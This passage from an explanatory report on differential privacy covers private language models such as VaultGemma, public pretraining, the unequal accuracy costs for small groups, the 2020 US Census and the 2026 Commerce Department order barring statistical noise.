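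The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers one sequence, not one person. Group privacy gives someone whose writing fills five sequences a guarantee of only about ε = 10. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two non-private models, Google's Gemma 3 1B and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All scores are percentages.

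| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models now match non-private models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from privacy, since VaultGemma uses the data and methods of Gemma 2.

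VaultGemma's dataset had on the order of ten billion sequences, so it did not have the data shortage that a small hospital does. For a dataset of that size, the formula n√(ε/T) gives a batch size of roughly 50 million, about a hundred times larger than the batches actually used. More text would therefore have reduced the noise very little, while larger batches would have reduced it substantially but required much more computation.

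Sinha and colleagues tested the differentially private model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued them as in the original. They detected no exact or close copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some.

Limiting memorisation may also make facts harder to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked VaultGemma and several non-private models to write encyclopedia articles, then used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has about twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles on these topics appeared after it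 was trained.

They also trained a small GPT-2 from random parameters on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Even at ε = 1,311, which offers no meaningful protection, the network learned only facts that appeared at least 30 times in each of 15 passes. At the strictest settings, ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none, even at 60 appearances per pass. A copy pretrained on public text needed fewer repetitions.

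## Starting from a model trained on public data

The usual way to train a neural network on a small private dataset is to start from one already trained on public data. Researchers call this first stage pretraining. The analyst then fine-tunes the model on the private records, usually with DP-SGD, and the privacy guarantee covers only those records. According to the review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), the public data need not resemble the private data or even have labels.

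Pretraining improves private models far more than non-private ones. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites scores for GPT-2 models that turn tables of facts into sentences. The scores measure overlap with human-written text, and higher is better.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 69.5 | 63.2 |
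| Random parameters | 65.7 | 24.3 |

Pretraining adds 4 points without privacy and 39 points with privacy. The pattern is similar for images. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 1 for a model pretrained on four billion web images, compared with the 39% at ε = 8 for private training from scratch.

### How many more examples privacy requires

The clearest test of dataset size is the few-shot study by Tobaben and colleagues, who varied the number of training images per category from 1 to 500. They fine-tuned a ResNet with 23.5 million parameters and a vision transformer, ViT-B, with 85.8 million, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large public image collection. The private datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain images of everyday objects in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN, which contains photos of house-number digits.

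They also compared training only the final layer (the head), the head plus FiLM layers, and the whole network. FiLM layers rescale and shift signals inside the network and add only 11,648 parameters in the ResNet. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ViT-B with FiLM.

| Dataset | Images per category | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23.8 | 37.5 | 58.6 | 71.5 | 95.3 |
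| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.1 | 15.5 | 35.3 | 53.3 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| SVHN | 10 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 31.0 |
| SVHN | 100 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 30.3 | 53.4 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | 500 | 43.7 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 83.7 | 93.6 |

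On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, differential privacy lowers accuracy by 72 percentage points with 10 images per category, 8 with 100 and 2 with 500. On SVHN, the drop is 20 points with 10 images per category, 71 with 100 and 50 with 500. It grows before it shrinks, as it did on MNIST, because even the non-private model learns little from 10 images per category.

Without privacy, ViT-B with FiLM reaches 79% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from five images per category. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Tobaben and colleagues estimated that matching this takes 32 times as many images at ε = 1, or 16,000 in total instead of 500. At ε = 8 it takes about 8 times as many.

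The full study averages over datasets and networks. At ε = 1, matching non-private accuracy took about 20 times as many images when only the head was trainable and 35 times as many when every parameter was. At ε = 8, it took 4 to 8 times as many. For both easy and hard datasets, the multiplier was about 30 at ε = 1 and 6 at ε = 8, so raising ε eightfold cut the data requirement about fivefold. The trade-off that McKenna and colleagues found for language models trained from scratch implies a similar factor of 5.6.

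These multipliers apply only to non-private baselines trained on 5 or 10 images per category, and they may be too low. Tobaben and colleagues set δ = 1/n, which is 0.02 for a dataset of 50 images, and a stricter δ would require more noise, especially for the smallest datasets. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for each model without counting the privacy loss from this tuning.

Even so, pretraining makes much smaller datasets usable. Training only the head of a pretrained ViT-B on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 93.9% accuracy at ε = 2. Ganesh and colleagues cite 64.9% for training from scratch at the same ε on the full dataset, which is 50 times as large. The from-scratch result used a stricter δ of 10⁻⁵.

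Tobaben and colleagues also used VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 varied datasets with 1,000 training images each. The table shows ViT-B's average accuracy in percent.

| Trained parameters | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 29.4 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
| Head and FiLM | 28.8 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| All | 26.1 | 34.3 | 43.8 | 51.8 | 71.3 |

Without privacy, training more parameters gives higher accuracy. At ε = 1 the order reverses.

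The averages combine very different results from datasets of the same size. On Patch Camelyon, which has two categories of tissue image, training the head gave 79.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 83.8% without privacy. On Sun397, which has 397 types of scene and so only two or three images of each, accuracy was 3.5% at ε = 1 and 51.0% without privacy. On a dataset of retina images, the classifiers predicted the most common category at every privacy level, so accuracy barely changed, from 73.8% without privacy to 73.3% with it.

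Training without privacy also exposes small datasets more than large ones. Tobaben and colleagues attacked ResNet models to identify the images they were trained on. With 10 CIFAR-100 images per category and only the head trained, without privacy, the attack identified 82.2% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. At ε = 2 with FiLM, it identified 0.3%. Non-private models became less vulnerable as the number of images per category grew.

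Later work from the same Helsinki group suggests that poorly chosen settings can add to the measured loss of accuracy. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a higher clipping threshold works better under strong privacy, whereas existing theory implies that a lower one should. Using one threshold and batch size for every task reduced accuracy, particularly when they moved from loose to strict privacy or from ample to limited computing power.

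### Training only the last layer

Training only the head makes the loss convex. The rest of the network stays fixed and turns each image into features (768 for ViT-B), and the head is a logistic regression on those features. The convex theory therefore covers a method that analysts use on small datasets.

With two categories, the feature vectors have rank at most 768, so Song and colleagues' rank-dependent bound applies. If the analyst scales each feature vector to length 1 or less and the best head also has length 1, the bound on excess empirical risk is 0.15 for 1,000 records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A head that ignores the data can have an excess empirical risk of up to 1.

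However, even the best head trained on fixed features may perform poorly. On SVHN with 500 images per category, a non-private head reached 52.6% accuracy, while training all of ViT-B reached 94.2%.

Training the whole network instead of only the head makes the loss non-convex again and, for CIFAR-100, raises the number of parameters, d, from about 77,000 to 86 million. This multiplies √d by 33, but the accuracy of ViT-B at ε = 1 changed much less than this suggests. With 100 images per category, accuracy was 70.9% when only the head was trained and 62.7% when the whole network was trained. With 500 images per category, it was 85.1% and 85.7%, respectively.

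### Gradients in a few directions

One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes a model mainly in a few directions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that the convex bounds can be independent of the number of parameters if gradients are small in most directions. This extends the rank-dependent bounds, which require gradients to be exactly zero outside a few directions.

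Let G_k be the longest that a gradient of the average loss can be after removing its components along the k most important directions. Suppose G_k is at most L/k^c for every k and some c above 1/2. Noise in the k main directions then adds an excess risk of order

LD√(k log(1/δ))/(εn),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best model. The remaining directions add about LD/k^c. A larger k raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best choice gives a bound of order

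LD · (√log(1/δ)/(εn))^(2c/(1+2c)).

This bound does not depend on d. With c = 1, L = D = ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and constants left out, it is 0.024 for 1,000 records, while the general bound for seven million parameters is 9.8, which is vacuous. However, the new bound shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows. Ten times as many records reduce it by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for the general bound. The best k also grows with the dataset, from about 40 directions for 1,000 records to about 190 for 10,000. Because the new bound is proportional to D, pretraining can also help by starting the model closer to the best parameters.

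To test whether real gradients behave this way, Li and colleagues fine-tuned about seven million parameters of a language model, DistilRoBERTa, to classify the sentiment of more than 60,000 film-review excerpts. Accuracy was about 90% at ε = 8 and 92% without privacy. They then found the main directions of the gradients from 2,000 updates and trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 100 directions. DP-SGD still added noise to all seven million parameters, but accuracy was as high as before.

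This supports the explanation but, as the paper acknowledges, does not confirm the theorem's condition. The size of the gradients along successive directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6). But G_k combines all the remaining directions, so if that trend continued, it would fall only as about k^(−0.1), too slowly to meet the condition. Random variation between batches may account for some of the gradient in those remaining directions. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which a language model does not have.

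### A better starting point

Ganesh and colleagues propose that training a network has two phases. The algorithm first chooses a basin, a region of parameter values around one minimum, and then descends within it. Choosing the basin is the harder phase under privacy. For example, finding the k coins most likely to land heads among d coins takes on the order of log d flips of each coin without privacy, but √k·log d with it. The algorithm can use public data to choose the basin, then use private data to adapt the model to the task.

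They construct a loss for which this is provably true. The construction has a size parameter p. When p = 100, the learner has 100 public records and 10,000 private ones, with ε = 1. The learner must solve two averaging problems, and the second affects the loss only once the first is nearly solved.

- The first problem has p⁴ = 100 million parameters. For private averaging, the error is of order d/(ε²n²) + 1/n, which is about 1 here, so the private records are useless. The 100 public records give an error of about 1/100.
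- The second has only 100 parameters, but its loss counts 100 times as much. The public records give a weighted error of about 1. The private records give about 0.01.

Pretraining on the public records and fine-tuning on the private ones therefore solves both problems, while using either dataset alone leaves a large excess risk. A second theorem covers public data from a different distribution. If the public records contain no information about the second problem, they are not enough on their own, however many there are.

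The theorems show that public data can be necessary, but they don't show that it is necessary for any particular neural network. Ganesh and colleagues also prove a version of the first theorem for convex losses on a bounded set, so the effect does not require a non-convex loss.

They tested whether early training is especially sensitive to noise. They treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and 58,000 as private, and varied how many of 200 passes over the public images came before private training and how many came after. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before. In another test, without public data, they reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1, the difference was only 0.4 points.

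They also compared speech-recognition models. A model pretrained on 10% of the recordings and fine-tuned privately on the rest ended in the same basin as a non-private model. One trained privately from scratch ended in a different basin, with a region of higher loss in between. This comparison used a single two-dimensional slice of the loss, calculated on only 128 recordings.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, explain the benefit through the curvature of the loss instead. They estimate how much one DP-SGD step with the best learning rate lowers the population loss, per record in the batch:

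|G|⁴ / (2·[B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²tr(H)/(Bc²)]).

G is the average gradient, H the matrix of curvatures, Σ the variation in gradients between records, B the batch size, σ the noise multiplier, and c the average factor by which clipping scales the gradients. Only the last term in the brackets comes from privacy noise. It is proportional to tr(H), the total curvature, because the noise moves the parameters in every direction and increases the loss more in directions where it curves sharply.

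Training ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 from scratch raised the total curvature within five passes over the data, and it stayed high until about the fortieth. During fine-tuning it fell quickly, so the same noise did less damage. Lower curvature matters more for small datasets. Other things equal, a dataset a tenth as large needs ten times the noise multiplier, which makes the noise term in the formula a hundred times as large. A flatter loss can offset some of that increase.

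Larger batches help only partly. They shrink the noise term but increase B·GᵀHG, so beyond some batch size each record contributes less. Bu and colleagues instead pretrained on a public 10% of their data, then continued training privately on the rest, reaching 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet-21k at ε = 8.

### The dispute over public data

Tramèr and colleagues question whether a model built this way should be called private. Data on the web can be sensitive even when anyone can read it, and fine-tuning with differential privacy does not protect it. GPT-2 can reproduce one man's phone number and address, which he had published alongside a technical document. Its training data also included a transcript of a private chat whose participants probably did not know it was online. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving, the man's details can still leak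 without violating the formal guarantee.

Another objection is that success on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 may reflect better public models rather than better private learning. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what it is supposed to learn from the private data. CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without using any CIFAR-10 training data, which amounts to ε = 0.

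Models trained on public data can do poorly on medical images. BASIC-L, another model trained on web data, scores 85.7% on ImageNet without using ImageNet's training images, but only 59.6% on Patch Camelyon, where guessing gives 50%. The private ViT-B head that Tobaben and colleagues trained on 1,000 Patch Camelyon images scored 79.8% at ε = 1. The two models differ, but the comparison suggests that a small private dataset can add information missing from the public data.

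The few-shot results also support part of the objection. Tobaben and colleagues measured how far each dataset was from the pretraining data by how much accuracy a non-private model lost when they trained only its head. The model lost 1% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 53% on SVHN. With 100 images per category, privacy reduced accuracy least on CIFAR-10 and most on SVHN. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would have made private fine-tuning on small datasets look much easier than it often is.

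The most accurate pretrained models are also often too large to run on a phone or laptop, so their users have to send private data to a company's servers. Training the model with differential privacy does not protect the data they send. Tramèr and colleagues note that developers have since put much effort into smaller models that can run on personal devices.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) responds to the objection about benchmarks by testing on chest X-rays. Models pretrained on natural images and fine-tuned privately came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can transfer to specialised data, but note that the study did not include a private model trained from scratch for comparison. The X-ray collections also contain hundreds of thousands of images, so the results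 are weak evidence of how well the method would work with a small clinic's data.

*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) proposes standard tests focused on privacy-sensitive fields, partly because published results use such different public datasets that they are hard to compare.

The choice of pretraining data affects how much accuracy a model loses under differential privacy. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares starting points for private chest X-ray classifiers. Models pretrained on natural images, with or without labels, lost more accuracy under privacy than models pretrained on X-rays. Pretraining on the X-rays with differential privacy lowered the classifiers' average score by about 5%, but at ε of 1 or less they still outperformed those pretrained on natural images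 on every dataset. A hospital with few records could therefore start from a model that a larger institution has trained privately on similar images. The private pretraining would also protect the people in the larger institution's data.

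## Small groups inside large datasets

A hospital with 100,000 records can train a private model with a very small excess empirical risk and still predict badly for some of its patients, because excess empirical risk is an average over all records. Suppose 1,000 patients, or 1%, belong to a group whose average loss rises by 0.5, while everyone else's loss stays the same. The overall average rises by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. For a patient in the group, a rise of 0.5 in logistic loss could mean that the model's predicted probability of the correct outcome falls from 82% to 50%.

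### What an average guarantees for a group

If a group makes up a share p of the records and nobody else's loss falls, the group's excess risk can be as large as the overall excess risk divided by p. For the central convex bound, this gives

LR√(d log(1/δ))/(εnp).

Since np is the number of people in the group, this bound is the same as for a separate dataset of that size, and belonging to a larger dataset does not improve it. With ten model parameters, L = R = ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷ and the bound's constant of 4, the bound is 0.0005 for all 100,000 patients, 0.05 for a group of 1,000 and 0.5 for a group of 100.

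A group can lose even more if privacy improves the model's predictions for everyone else. In the earlier example of ten hospital bills, clipping caused an excess risk of 0.40. The loss rose by 8.4 for the one patient with an $11,000 bill, 21 times the average increase, and fell by 0.49 for each of the nine patients with $1,000 bills.

### Accuracy by group in neural networks

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov tested whether DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. The table shows the sizes of the groups they compared.

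| Task | Larger group | Smaller group | Effect of DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photos | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | Almost no loss for the larger group, a much bigger one for the smaller |
| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | Almost no loss on large categories, a clear loss on small ones |
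| Handwritten digits | About 6,000 images of a 2 | 500 images of an 8 | From 99% to 98% for 2s, from 97% to 77% for 8s |

For the digits, they removed more than 90% of the 8s from MNIST and trained a network at a stated ε of 6.23, which is slightly too low. On images with the same mix of digits as the training data, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points if accuracy fell by 20 points on the 8s and one point on the other digits.

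Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, as did noise alone. The large loss appeared only when training used both. A random batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. After 60 passes over the data, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. Clipping cut each image's gradient to a length of at most 1, so the few 8s in a batch had little influence compared with the noise. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε.

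Average accuracy can hide a change in which users benefit from a model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained models to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Accuracy was 18.3% without privacy and just over 18% with it, at an ε above 10. The private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with extremely small vocabularies, because it tended to predict very common words.

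### Why group size is not the only cause

Some small groups lose little accuracy. Reptiles were fairly rare in the species data, yet the private model classified them well. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, explain such cases by calculating excess risk separately for each group. For output perturbation with a convex loss, the excess risk of group a is approximately

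½s²·tr(H_a),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter and tr(H_a) is the total curvature of the group's average loss at the non-private model. The slope of the group's loss drops out because the noise is as likely to move a parameter up as down.

The group's size does not appear in this formula. The noise s shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of people in the whole dataset, so a small group benefits from the other records. Its loss in practice can therefore be far below the general guarantee, which covers the worst case.

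Curvature differs between groups. In the clinic's one-parameter logistic model, a patient with test score x and predicted probability q adds q(1 − q)x² to the curvature. With x = 1, a patient adds 0.25 at q = 50% and 0.0475 at q = 95%, so the same noise raises the loss about five times as much for the patient at 50%. Doubling x at the same q multiplies the effect by four. Noise can therefore raise the loss more for a group with many predictions near 50% or unusually large feature values than for another group of the same size.

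Under DP-SGD, noise again does the most harm to groups whose loss has high curvature, while clipping mainly harms groups with large gradients. Tran and colleagues give a condition under which clipping increases the loss more for one group than for another. The condition includes each group's share of the data, but they found in their experiments that this share "may not play a prime role". Their proof for clipping assumes a smooth convex loss, though the same patterns appeared when they trained neural networks.

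This is compatible with the MNIST result, in which 8s lost accuracy after most of them had been removed from the training data. With few examples, the network learned the 8s slowly, so their gradients stayed long and clipping removed most of their influence. Group size matters here because it affects the gradients, and a large group with long gradients can lose accuracy in the same way.

Tran and colleagues also added a penalty to the training loss for differences between groups in curvature and in the effects of clipping. On a bank marketing dataset, this reduced excess risk for both the majority and the minority and narrowed the gap between them. The method slows training and requires the analyst to know each person's group.

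### Whether better settings remove the gap

Many of these experiments used settings that worked well for non-private models. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal losses largely disappear if the analyst tunes the private model itself. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (October 2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each.

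DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six datasets when it used the non-private model's settings and the best clipping threshold. Tuning the private model for accuracy raised its overall accuracy on all six. It narrowed two of the four widened gaps but eliminated only one, on a dataset for predicting re-arrest. On MNIST with about 90% of the 8s removed, tuning did not significantly narrow the gap.

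The two studies used different measures. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Demelius and colleagues found that accuracy and AUC can give different results. On an income-prediction dataset, DP-SGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC.

Tuning is still worthwhile, because the best private settings gave higher accuracy and more predictable accuracy gaps. However, the reported ε does not include the privacy lost through tuning. Choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would probably have helped little, since the most accurate private models had similar gaps. Demelius and colleagues also tested a version of DP-SGD that scales all gradients by the same factor to preserve their average direction. After tuning, it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the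 six datasets.

### Noise in counts of small groups

Statistical offices publish separate counts for each group, so a small group cannot benefit from other people's records as it can in a shared model. In March 2025, NIST announced the final version of SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. Gary Howarth, who helped write the guidelines, said in the announcement that small groups "tend to stand out more, so you may need to add more noise".

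Standard mechanisms add the same amount of noise to every count, so only the relative error is larger for a small group. Small groups stand out in a table without noise, but the standard amount of noise already protects their members as well as anyone else's.

Adding more noise to small counts could break the privacy guarantee. Suppose an office doubles the Laplace noise whenever the true count is below 20. One person can change a count from 20 to 19, which makes a very large error far more likely. The ratio of the error's probability at 19 to its probability at 20 grows without limit as the error grows, so the method does not provide pure differential privacy at any ε.

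Howarth's advice would make sense if an office chose a smaller ε in advance for a vulnerable group to give its members stronger protection. An office that wants equally useful figures for small groups has to choose a larger ε for them, which gives their members weaker protection. Noise equal to 1% of the count requires ε = 0.14 for a group of 1,000 people and ε = 1.4 for a group of 100.

### Small areas in the 2020 US Census

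The US Census Bureau faced this problem in 2020, when it used differential privacy to protect tables for areas as small as a city block. According to the Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), about 57% of people in the 2010 Census had a combination of age, sex, race and Hispanic origin that nobody else in their block shared.

The system, called the TopDown Algorithm, adds noise to counts at every level from the nation to the block. It then adjusts the noisy counts so they are whole numbers, never negative and consistent with one another. The Bureau published some figures without noise, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block. For the data that states use to redraw voting districts, it chose ε = 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. It set the value for people to meet accuracy targets for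 redistricting, and that value is well above the limit of about 10 that deep learning practitioners accept.

The Census Bureau measured the errors from its 2020 disclosure avoidance system by running it on 2010 data. The Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022) reports that for a city of 2,500 people, the system changes the total population by between −5 and +6 in 90% of cases. For counties, the range is −4 to +4. An error of 5 people is 0.2% of the city's population, while an error of 4 is about 0.004% of the average county's, which was about 98,000 in 2010.

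By comparison, the Census Bureau estimates that missed people, duplicates and reporting mistakes can change a county's count by between −248 and +230. Privacy noise is therefore a minor source of error at the county level. These figures cover only total population. In a block with 20 residents, an error of five people would be a quarter of the population, and tables by age and race divide such blocks into smaller cells.

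Critics concentrated on small areas. Swanson and Cossman compared test versions of the 2020 system with published 2010 data for census blocks in Mississippi and found substantial errors in four case studies. However, the test versions, from May 2020 and April 2021, were not the final system. The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* also points out that the published 2010 data already contained errors from swapping, an older method that exchanges households between areas. Some of the differences therefore come from swapping.

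The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supports the aim of stronger privacy protection but finds that the new system delayed releases, reduced the available data and lowered the quality of some of it. The main file of population and housing tables came out in May 2023, more than three years after Census Day, compared with 14 to 16 months for its 2010 counterpart. It had 36 tables at block level, down from 73 in 2010. The National Academies attribute the delay mainly to the Census Bureau's late decision to adopt an untested method without a backup plan, so the problems came from poor planning as well as noise. Data users also worried that errors might differ systematically between rural and urban areas and between more and less diverse ones.

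### The 2026 ban on noise

The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) from adding noise to the statistics they publish. The order, DAO 216-26, makes coarsening the preferred method of protection, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or combining areas. The agencies may also withhold figures (suppression), but only as a last resort. They are still legally required to keep individual answers confidential.

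The order gives few reasons. The Department of Commerce states that its primary objective is accurate and objective information and that using any noise is inconsistent with its policies. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that using differential privacy in 2020 led to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) gives another argument for the order, which is that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression more easily than those of noise. This is a strong argument against swapping, because the Bureau has to keep its details secret. It is weaker against differential privacy, because an agency can publish both the method and the expected errors, as the Bureau did for the city of 2,500 people.

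Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, published an objection to the order, *An American privacy emergency* (2026), which many other researchers co-signed. Dwork predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. She and the co-signers say that political interest, not scientific merit, drove the order and that the department bypassed legally required procedures. They also point out that the ban goes far beyond differential privacy, covering swapping, which the census had used since 1990, and the noise that has protected detailed employment statistics since 2002.

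An example about breweries shows that coarsening can fail to protect confidentiality. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing exact figures for a single business would be illegal, so the Census Bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses each.

Suppose the North Bend brewery has 12 employees and the North Bend bottler 5, while the South Bend brewery has 20 and the South Bend bottler 8. The totals are 17 for North Bend, 28 for South Bend, 32 for brewing and 13 for bottling. These four totals do not determine any one business's employment. But suppose the Bureau also published the total for publicly owned businesses, which is 20 and covers the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Anyone could then add the three totals that include the North Bend brewery, 17 + 32 + 20 = 69, and subtract the county total of 45. The result, 24, is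 twice that brewery's employment, so totals that each look safe alone would together reveal a confidential number.

In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines writes that the Census Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 Census because, of the methods that stopped attackers from reconstructing individual records, it kept the statistics most useful. Desfontaines concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those from 2010, but attributes this to the Bureau's discovery that the 2010 method was unsafe. On this view, restoring the earlier accuracy would also bring back the earlier privacy risk.

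### What coarser tables cost small places

Rounding also causes larger relative errors for small groups. An office that rounds to the nearest ten publishes a count of 14 as 10, an error of 29%, but rounding changes the published population of a large city by a negligible percentage. The errors have a standard deviation of about 2.9, similar to Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Unlike Laplace noise, they never exceed five. But rounding does not provide differential privacy. An attacker who already knows who 14 members of a group are and sees a published count of 20 can tell that the group has at least one more member.

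Suppression removes small places from the tables. In its 2021 comparison of methods, the Census Bureau tested 2010 Census data with the suppression rules it had last used in 1980. More than 80% of blocks, block groups and tracts would have had no data in two key redistricting tables, which count adults by race and by Hispanic origin. The remaining places would have had highly accurate data, but the Bureau concluded that the losses were unacceptable and that suppression could not work for a modern census.

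Coarsening and suppression therefore distribute the loss of accuracy differently than noise does. With noise, every area gets a figure, and the figures for the smallest areas are the least reliable. With the other two methods, large areas can have exact or nearly exact figures, while many small ones have only broad categories or nothing. This may suit someone who studies states or large cities. A town that needs to know how many of its residents are over 65 could be worse off, because it can use a noisy count with a known margin of error but not a count that the Bureau has withheld.

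Economic data have the same problem. EIG's *A New Threat to Economic Data* describes Census Bureau statistics on hiring, job losses and earnings by industry, place and worker characteristics. The Bureau can publish them in such detail only because it adds noise.

### Since the order

In August 2026, the Census Bureau acknowledged that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and population groups, and said it was looking for ways to meet their needs. At a meeting of statisticians in Boston that month, the bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any products because of the order, as Hart reports. They also conceded they will no longer be able to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Both statements can be true, since a product can continue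 with fewer tables or less detail.

The change will take several years. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey of households, will move to the new methods gradually, and the first five-year file that fully complies should appear in 2029. APDU, an association of data users, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order has already delayed the survey indefinitely. For now, the Bureau will keep adding noise to a group of statistics on jobs and workers, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply the underlying data.

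Hart reports that the Bureau still allows one form of randomness, probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a number is rounded up or down. An internal review must approve its use for each product, and the 2030 Census cannot use it.

BEA was about to start adding noise when the order came out. It switched to combining and rounding figures, and says this lets it publish more data while protecting companies' answers. Coarser methods may therefore suit some economic statistics better than they suit a census with billions of small cells.

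For the 2030 Census, the Bureau plans to publish a trial set of tables in 2027, and public comments will inform its decisions in 2028. It has not yet said how it will assess the risk that someone could combine coarser tables to identify people. The answers at risk may also become more sensitive. Hardy said at a Harvard panel on October 1 that the White House budget office was reviewing the addition of a citizenship question (*Counted*, 2026).
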